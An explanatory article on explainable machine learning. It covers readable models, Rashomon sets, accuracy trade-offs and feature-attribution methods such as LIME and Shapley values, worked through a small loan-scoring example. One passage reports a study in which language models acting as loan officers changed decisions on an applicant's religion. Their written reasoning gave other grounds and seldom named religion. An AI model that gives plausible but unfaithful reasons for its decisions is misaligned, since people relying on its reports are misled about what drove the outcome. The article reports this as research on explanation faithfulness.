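# Explainable machine learning as a public investment: interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and their limits

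## What it means to explain a machine-learned decision

Explainable machine learning, which many researchers call explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the US standards agency NIST, that machine-learned models now contribute to medical diagnoses, evaluate loan applications and recommend jail sentences.

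Early AI systems worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, which served as a rough explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account of a research programme at the US defence research agency, Gunning and Aha recall that those systems proved too brittle for the real world. The methods that replaced them learn from data and perform far better, but they leave no trace that a person can follow. Some researchers have responded by building models that people can read directly, while others keep the opaque model and produce an explanation afterwards.

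### What a model is, and a small one to work with

A model here is a function that turns inputs into a score, a class or a piece of text. Training fits this function to data. A lender, for instance, has records showing how many credit lines and earlier defaults each past borrower had, and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the function's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, until the outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then applies the function to new applicants.

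In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) fitted models to real data on home-equity credit lines from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score. Their most accurate model matched the label in the data, creditworthy or not, 74.75% of the time. A fitted model captures regularities in old records and can be wrong about many individuals. An explanation of such a model describes how the model works, but not why people default on loans.

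An invented example, small enough to check by hand, will help with the definitions. A lender's model has three yes/no inputs, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- I: the applicant has a steady income.
- P: the applicant has no missed payments.
- T: the applicant's account is older than two years.

The fitted formula is

Score = 40 + 20I + 10P + 20IP

and the lender approves anyone who scores 70 or more. A steady income adds 20 points and a clean payment record adds 10. The last term adds another 20 points only when an applicant has both, so the value of each input depends on the other. Among the lender's applicants I and P are independent and each equals 1 half the time, which puts a quarter of applicants in each row below.

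| I | P | T in the lender's data | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approve |

T is on the application form but not in the formula, so the age of the account never changes a score. In the lender's data, however, T always equals P, so every customer with an older account has a clean record and every customer with a newer one has missed a payment. A formula with T in place of P would give each applicant in the data the same score as the real formula does, so somebody who saw only the records and the scores could not tell which of the two inputs the model uses. Inputs in real data rarely match this perfectly, but closely correlated inputs are common.

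The example applicant has a steady income, at least one missed payment and an account no more than two years old (I = 1, P = 0, T = 0). The applicant scores 60, and the lender refuses the loan.

### Why many models cannot be read

Anyone can work through the loan formula by hand. Most models in use are harder to follow because they are black boxes, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as functions that are either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by their owners.

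A decision tree is a set of if-then rules, and a person can trace one case through it. A random forest trains many such trees on different random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. A person can still read each tree, but Davis and colleagues consider the combined conditions impossible to interpret. A deep neural network has no parts that can be read this way. Its inputs pass through several layers of calculation in which thousands of parameters interact. The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, as in the IP term of the loan formula, but on a much larger scale.

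Large language models are even more complex. GPT-3, now an old one, has 175 billion parameters. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), adds that these models choose each next word partly by a random draw among the likely candidates, so the same input may produce different outputs. The paper also cites research suggesting that people can grasp only about seven rules at once. By that measure, even a list of forty plain rules is hard to follow.

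A model can also be hard to read because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Disclosure might be enough to make a secret model readable if the formula turned out to be simple. It would help much less with a large language model. Some developers already publish all of their models' parameters, and outsiders still struggle to predict how those models will behave. The users of a model are not always better informed than the public. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

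An interpretable model avoids the problem because its builders limit its form, for example to a few inputs or a short list of rules, so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The loan formula is one such model. Phillips and colleagues say that such a model is itself the explanation.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate procedure produces after training. Often the procedure only has to submit inputs and observe the outputs, so it can be used on secret models as well as complicated ones. But the explanation may disagree with the model. Rudin argues that it must disagree somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, and nobody would need the black box.

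That argument favours interpretable models, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that gives each word a weight. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

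The key terms also have no settled definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to that output, and they note that a 2023 NIST document nearly reverses the two.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why one applicant scored 60, while a global explanation covers what raises or lowers scores in general. The coefficients of a simple formula provide both, since they describe the whole model and a person can plug in one applicant's values to see how that score came about. A black box usually needs different techniques for each, and a good explanation of one decision may not help explain the model as a whole, or vice versa.

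### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can be good in two separate senses. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often don't say which they are measuring. Neither measures the quality of the decision, since a bad decision can have a faithful explanation, which is often what an investigator wants.

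A recent experiment on loan decisions shows that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, writing out their reasoning before approving or rejecting each one. The researchers compared the results for paired versions of the applications that differed in a single respect.

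One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when rejecting the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when approving it. It did not cite religion as a factor in either decision.

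A single reversal like this could be chance, but over all 2,500 applications the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap far too consistent to be luck. Only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision flipped cited religion as a reason. The average effect is small, but a loan officer who saw only one explanation would have had no cause for suspicion, because each one reads well by itself.

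An explanation can also predict a model's outputs very well and still be unfaithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model meant to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, which the first model does not use. The same problem can arise with the loan model. In the lender's records, "the account is too new" fits every refusal of an applicant with a steady income, but it is false because T has no effect on the score. An applicant who believed it might wait for the account to age and then be refused again.

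Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge cautious.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by inspecting it more carefully, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Faithfulness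 is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### Who wants an explanation, and what for

What counts as a sufficient explanation depends on who is asking for it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a review of European legal requirements, identifies four audiences: the person affected by a decision, the human operator of the system, the team that develops it, and the regulator, judge or auditor who examines it later.

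The person affected wants to contest the decision or to get a different one next time. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs to know the actual grounds for it, in case the record of a missed payment is a mistake. Getting a better result next time requires advice that the applicant can act on. Both needs call for a local explanation in plain language, which the applicant usually has time to study.

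An operator, such as a loan officer who sees the score before signing off, has to decide whether to rely on the model in a particular case. Gunning and Aha list the questions such a user would ask a system, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The second question concerns the model's general strengths and weaknesses, so operators also need some global knowledge. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasoning behind its assessment of a particular patient. Operators also tend to be short of time, and someone who reviews every alert for possible money laundering cannot read a report on each one.

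Developers want to find and fix faults. A developer of the loan model would want to know whether it relies on P or on T, because the two might stop being correlated once the lender attracts a different kind of customer. Developers can handle technical detail, and much of the field developed to serve them, which helps explain why so many methods produce output that a layperson cannot use.

A regulator looks beyond individual decisions to the model's overall behavior. A bank supervisor may ask whether a model discriminates unlawfully or underprices risk, and how it would behave in a severe downturn. Answering these questions requires global explanations and extensive documentation, although a court hearing one applicant's complaint would also need a local explanation.

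*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality and accountability auditors and regulators look for may clash with the simplicity end users seek. A complete and accurate account of a model may be useless to a credit applicant, and a one-line reason that suits the applicant may give an auditor almost nothing to check. Davis and colleagues addressed each audience separately. From the same credit data, they produced reasons for individual predictions for the lender, stress tests for the regulator, suggested steps towards approval for the applicant, and, for data scientists, a pair of simple rules that accounted for up to 72% of the cases.

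Governments demand explanations because people cannot effectively challenge decisions about their lives without them. Supervisors need them too, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues stress, to hold firms to account and to be sure of catching unlawful discrimination. Governments also pay for the research because private industry underfunds it. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university teams seeking funds for work on interpretability and related problems, attributes this shortfall to national security's need for AI that meets demands with no immediate commercial payoff.

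## Models that people can read directly

One way to meet these demands is to fit a model simple enough to read instead of a black box. Restricting a model's form this way often makes training computationally much harder. For tabular data, most interpretable models are points tables, small decision trees or sums of curves.

### Points tables

A points table, or scoring system, gives a whole number of points for each fact about a person and adds them up. Criminologists and doctors wrote such tables by hand long before machine learning. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model of parole violations. Anyone could read that table, but this did not make it fair to give people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

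The loan model fits the format easily:

| Item | Points available | Example applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 | 40 |
| Steady income | 20 | 20 |
| No missed payments | 10 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 20 | 0 |
| Total (approve at 70) | 90 | 60 |

A reader can see that the applicant is 10 points short and that a clean payment record would have added 30. If the lender needs only the decision, a smaller table gives the same one, with one point for a steady income, one for a clean record, and approval at two points.

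Newer methods choose the points by optimisation. The RiskSLIM algorithm, which *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes, searches for whole numbers b₁, b₂ and so on, for instance between −10 and 10, that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here n is the number of people in the data, xᵢⱼ is person i's value on input j, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened to that person and −1 if not. The first part, the logistic loss, grows when someone has a high score but the outcome did not happen, or a low score but it did. The second part adds λ for every line in the table, so a larger λ produces a shorter table.

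Rudin shows a table that RiskSLIM produced to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five lines, three about earlier arrests and two about age at release. Each line adds or subtracts one point. A second table converts the total into a risk, from 11.9% at −1 through 50% at 1 to 95.3% at 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

A common shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its decimal weights. Rounding can spoil calibration, the match between the stated risks and how often the outcome happens, in ways that are difficult to repair, according to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. An earlier method, SLIM, minimises the number of wrong decisions instead of the logistic loss, so it suits a single yes/no cut-off better than a scale of risks (*Interpretability and Explainability*, 2020). Exact searches become much slower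 as the number of inputs grows. *FasterRisk* (2022) speeds up the search by first finding good decimal weights for a short list of inputs, and it returns a collection of good tables for the user to choose from.

### Sparse decision trees

As a decision tree, the loan model asks at most two questions:

- Does the applicant have a steady income?
  - No: refuse.
  - Yes: has the applicant missed any payments?
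    - Yes: refuse.
    - No: approve.

The tree has three end points, or leaves. The example applicant answers yes to both questions and is refused. A reader can see the exact conditions behind the decision, but no longer how close the applicant came to approval.

Methods for fitting sparse trees minimise

(share of training cases that the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Suppose the lender fits a tree to the decisions in its own records. The three-leaf tree makes no errors, so its penalized error is 0.03. A one-leaf tree that refuses everybody is wrong about a quarter of applicants, so its penalized error is 0.26. If the lender set λ above 0.125, the one-leaf tree would have the lower penalized error, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter tree.

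Older methods such as CART, from 1984, build a tree greedily, picking the best first question, then the next, and never going back. This approach can go wrong with data like the loan example, where asking about income alone removes no errors because half the applicants with a steady income are still refused. The benefit appears only after the second question, so a procedure that counted errors one step at a time would miss it. CART uses a subtler measure and would avoid this mistake, but Rudin notes that greedy methods can use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate.

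*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) replaces greedy construction with branch-and-bound search. The algorithm starts with small trees and calculates, for each one, the lowest total penalty for errors and leaves that any extension could have. If that bound is no better than the penalty of the best tree found so far, the algorithm discards every extension without examining it. In the loan example, once the search has found the tree with a penalty of 0.03, it can discard all trees with four or more leaves, since their leaves alone add at least 0.04. Other bounds come from the data. For example, if two applicants have identical inputs but different outcomes, every tree must misclassify one of them. When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree of the permitted kind has a lower penalty than the best one found.

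Optimal trees can be considerably more accurate than other trees of the same size. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compared 16-leaf trees from three methods on a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions. Its own method, GOSDT, was 90.9% accurate, against 86.9% and 82.4% for two rivals that wasted leaves on useless questions. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) put the practical limit for a search of about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes/no inputs. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) then sped up GOSDT by using guesses from a black-box model.

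### Additive models

Trees and points tables cut a continuous input such as income into a few bands. A generalised additive model keeps the whole range and learns a curve for each input. With a few pairs of inputs added, its form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is a fixed conversion, which for yes/no outcomes turns a probability into log-odds. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a function of a pair of inputs. Training minimises ordinary prediction error, such as the logistic loss, over models of this form. No term may involve more than two inputs, but the curves can take almost any shape.

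The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from the software package *InterpretML* (2019). *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes the training algorithm, which cycles through the inputs and fits a very shallow tree to each one, making a small correction each time. After many rounds, the trees for an input add up to its curve. Repeating the process on random subsamples makes the curves smoother and gives each one a confidence interval. The algorithm then ranks all possible pairs of inputs and adds the most useful pairs to the model, ten by default.

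A reader sees one graph per input and a heatmap for each pair. The graphs are usually centred so that each averages zero. To explain one decision, the reader takes a number from each graph and heatmap and adds them up. The loan model has only yes/no inputs, so each graph has two points. Starting from the average score of 60, having a steady income adds 15 and lacking one subtracts 15, while the payment record adds or subtracts 10. The pair adds 5 if the applicant has both or neither and subtracts 5 otherwise. The example applicant gets 60 + 15 − 10 − 5 = 60, as before.

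The points table gave this applicant 20 points for steady income and the additive version gives 15, yet the two versions give every applicant the same total score. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) points out that an effect can be moved freely between an input's own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. EBMs fix the division with a convention called purification, which puts all of an input's separate effect into its own curve. So even in a model that anyone can read, the size of an input's contribution depends partly on the convention used to divide effects among terms.

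### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She bases this partly on the claim that post-hoc explanations of a black box must sometimes misdescribe it, and partly on what people can do with a model they can read.

People who can read a model can catch mistakes in its inputs. COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting re-arrest, needs more than 130 answers for each defendant, and if 1% of answers contain a typing error, more than half of defendants will have at least one error. People can also combine a readable model with facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. With an open formula, they could see the gap and allow for it. Readable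 models also help people repair the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is a three-rule model fitted to data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Another example is a 2018 contest in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest data, and an additive model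 won one of the prizes.

She argues that tools like COMPAS survive because a company cannot easily charge for three published rules. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build, and that many organisations have no staff who can build them.

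### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set collects these models. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the set contains every f with

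L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance that the analyst chooses.

Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can read. Noise in the outcomes makes a large set more likely. If two applicants fill in identical forms and only one repays, no model can be right about both. When such cases are common, even the best model makes many errors, and many others come close to it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and evidence that large sets go together with simple, accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the stronger claim that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems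 with noisy outcomes.

This makes a good simple model likely but does not guarantee one. It also suggests that simple models may fall short on problems with little noise, where the fine detail of a complicated function still improves the predictions.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

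The fullest recent test is less favourable. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks, and ran 16 kinds of model on them. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on about 91% of datasets. After tuning, the EBM scored 1236, well above linear models (882) and above random forests (1150), but below boosted trees, which are black boxes that add up corrections from many trees. The best of these, CatBoost, scored 1475, which implies that it beats the EBM on about four datasets in five. The benchmark includes no points tables or single trees.

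Elo scores reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so results on individual datasets are more informative. The table shows a selection of these. Yes/no outcomes are measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The two numerical outcomes are measured by the typical size of the error, so lower is better. The last column gives the score of the best of three pretrained models, a newer kind of black box.

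| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | AUC | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
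| Aerofoil noise | Error | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Protein structure | Error | 5.19 | 4.23 | 3.40 | 2.91 |

On home-equity credit, the EBM's shortfall of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between test samples. On the physical measurements, its errors are 45% to 76% larger than those of the best pretrained model. This is roughly what we would expect from the Rashomon argument, since loan repayment is much more random than the loudness of an aerofoil. The coupon data are an exception, because they also concern human choices but the EBM does clearly worse on them.

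Pretrained models have improved since that benchmark appeared. Developers train such a model once, often on millions of artificial tables, and it can then predict the outcome of a new loan application from a lender's past records without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one that beats tuned and combined versions of the leading boosted trees on about 80% of TabArena's comparisons. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Since EBMs already trailed boosted trees on average, the gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably widened.

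But the lead does not hold on every dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the boosted-tree method XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

Some researchers are trying to make the pretrained models themselves easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer so that every prediction is an average of past outcomes, with weights that people can see. Accuracy on 55 datasets stayed level with that of ordinary pretrained models. A loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but not why the model treated them as similar to the applicant, because the earlier layers that determine similarity remain opaque.

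Using a readable model may reduce accuracy very little or quite a lot, depending on the data. A loss of two percentage points would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000, which a public agency might or might not accept in return for decisions that people can check. Rudin's weaker proposal looks sensible because it would at least produce a figure for the loss in each case.

### Where legibility fails

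A model can have a readable form and still be too big to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that an EBM keeps at least one term for every input, whereas ordinary boosted trees can ignore irrelevant inputs. One TabArena dataset, Bioresponse, has more than 1,700 inputs, so its EBM has more than 1,700 graphs. Someone could still work through a single prediction by adding up all the numbers, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind. Single predictions are easier to follow in a large tree, because each case takes only one path. Outcomes with many classes also cause difficulties. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that preprocessing can change an input's unit or meaning, so even a clear graph may show a quantity the reader doesn't understand.

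A graph that is easy to read may still make no sense to an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) addresses this by first training a full EBM and then removing or adding terms on expert advice, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

Correlated inputs are a more awkward problem because the graphs look fine. In the lender's records, T (an account older than two years) always equals P (no missed payments). An EBM trains on each input in turn, so it would probably split the effect of the payment record between the two. It might produce two curves worth plus or minus 5 each instead of one worth plus or minus 10. The predictions on the lender's data would not change, but a reader would conclude that the payment record matters half as much as it does in the original formula, and that the age of the account matters just as much as the payment record.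 Each curve makes sense only alongside the other, but the graphs don't show this.

In images and text, a short list of inputs explains little, because a pixel means nothing apart from its neighbours and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it shows the user the matching parts. These networks have come close to the accuracy of the black boxes they were built from. The user can see which parts matched, but not why the network judged them similar. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have names for, then use those concepts to make the final prediction.

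### When equally good models give different reasons

The Rashomon effect supports the case for readable models, but it also weakens the idea that a decision has one true reason. Suppose two lenders start from the same records. One fits the original loan formula, and the other fits a version with T in place of P. Both models are short and completely open, and they agree about every applicant in the data. When the example applicant asks why the loan was refused, the first lender answers "a missed payment" and the second "the account is too new". Each answer is faithful to that lender's model. If the applicant reapplies once the account is more than two years old, the first model still gives 60 points, while the second gives 90.

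Real models differ in the same way. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes models whose accuracy on held-out data is indistinguishable but which process the information in substantially different ways. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, good models for the same data can also differ in fairness and in their predictions for particular people. A small change in the algorithm or the dataset may determine which model a lender gets. Averaging many good models into one does not necessarily help, because there may be many equally good averages (*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, 2018).

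The reason is only partly arbitrary, because some inputs matter in every good model. Nothing else in the lender's records can substitute for a steady income, so any accurate model has to use it. But the payment record might have its full 30-point effect on the example applicant in one good model and no effect in another. Researchers can now list or describe whole Rashomon sets for sparse trees and some additive models, so they can report the range of an input's importance across the set instead of a single figure.

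Rudin sees the surplus of good models as an opportunity, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. The first lender might defend its choice by arguing that a missed payment reflects the borrower's conduct, while the age of an account does not. Testing which of the two predicts repayment better would require new records from customers with old accounts and missed payments, or with new accounts and no missed payments.

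## Scoring the importance of each input: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

If two equally good models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, an explanation has to describe the model that made the decision. A lender that keeps a black box can try to do this with feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share of the output. The loan formula is simple enough to understand without attribution, so anyone can check the numbers against it. The common methods give the refused applicant (I = 1, P = 0, T = 0, score 60) noticeably different numbers, mainly because each compares the applicant with something different.

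### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the black box around a single case with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needed only the case itself and the ability to run the black box on other inputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in components that a person recognises, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
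2. Make many altered copies by randomly removing or changing some components.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted copies, and report its coefficients.

The last step looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

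Here f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original case x. The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

The loan model has only eight possible copies, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. The results below take D² to be the number of answers that differ from the applicant's.

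| Kernel width σ | Weight with one answer changed | Weight with two changed | I | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | Near 0 | Far smaller still | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 25.4 | 24.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Very wide | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

In a very narrow neighbourhood, only copies with a single change matter. Taking away the applicant's steady income lowers the score from 60 to 40, and a clean payment record raises it from 60 to 90, so the coefficients are 20 for income and 30 for a clean record. In a very wide neighbourhood, all combinations count equally and each coefficient is an average effect. Steady income adds 20 points for people with missed payments and 40 for people without, an average of 30. A clean record adds 10 points without a steady income and 30 with one, an average of 20.

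The ranking reverses at a width of about 0.95. One analyst could tell the applicant that the payment record matters most and another that income does, without either making a mistake. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for leaving such settings to rules of thumb. The wide version's linear model, 35 + 30I + 20P, also gives the applicant a score of 65 instead of the actual 60.

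Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits the copies, because no linear model will fit well if the black box is strongly curved even close to the case. The explanation also depends on the choice of components. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", removing patches cannot reveal that the overall colour is responsible.

Even a rough list of important inputs can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words, although they had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a pattern that would not hold outside this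 collection.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee made them popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. The inputs are the members of the team, and the amount to divide is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. In the lender's data the average is 60, the same as the applicant's score, so the contributions must add up to zero.

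The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set S of inputs, namely the score we would expect if we knew only those inputs. The usual way to get it is to keep the applicant's answers for the inputs in S, fill in the others from the lender's records, and average the resulting scores. Suppose for now that we fill in the missing answers without regard to the known ones. Then:

- With nothing known, the expected score is 60.
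- With only I known, it is 75, the average of 60 and 90.
- With only P known, it is 50, the average of 40 and 60.
- With both known, it is 60.

Knowing T never changes the expected score. The contributions of the other two inputs depend on the order in which we learn them. If income comes first, it adds 15 and the payment record then subtracts 15. If the payment record comes first, it subtracts 10 and income then adds 10. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which gives I = +12.5, P = −12.5 and T = 0.

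For M inputs, the general formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is what j adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three inputs, this is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 when S contains just one of them.

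The formula's appeal is that no other rule satisfies these four axioms, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference between the score and the average.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
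- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two value functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The proof that only one rule satisfies these axioms breaks v into simple pieces, each of which equals a fixed amount when every input in some group is known and zero otherwise. Inputs outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom. Members of the group share the amount equally by symmetry and efficiency, and linearity lets us add up the shares from all the pieces. In the loan example, the pieces are +15 for income, −10 for the payment record and −5 for the pair, the same three numbers the additive model produced earlier. Splitting the pair's −5 equally gives income a score of +12.5 and the payment record a score of −12.5.

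The single figure for each input therefore doesn't show how the inputs interact. It is also easy to misread as a prediction of how much the score would change if the input changed. The payment record's value is −12.5, but a clean record would raise this applicant's score by 30. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list this misreading among the errors they have found in published work.

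Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different requirements. One is consistency, which means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the earlier Saabas method for explaining trees breaks this rule, so an input's score can fall even when its influence on the model grows.

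### Filling in the missing inputs

The axioms don't specify how to obtain v. In the lender's records, T always equals P, so filling in missing answers independently makes the model score imaginary people who have a new account and a perfect record. Researchers can instead fill in missing answers only from records that match the known ones. They call the first method marginal or interventional, and the second conditional or observational.

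| Known inputs | Expected score, independent replacement | Expected score, conditional on the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| I | 75 | 75 |
| P | 50 | 50 |
| T | 60 | 50 |
| I and P | 60 | 60 |
| I and T | 75 | 60 |
| P and T | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |

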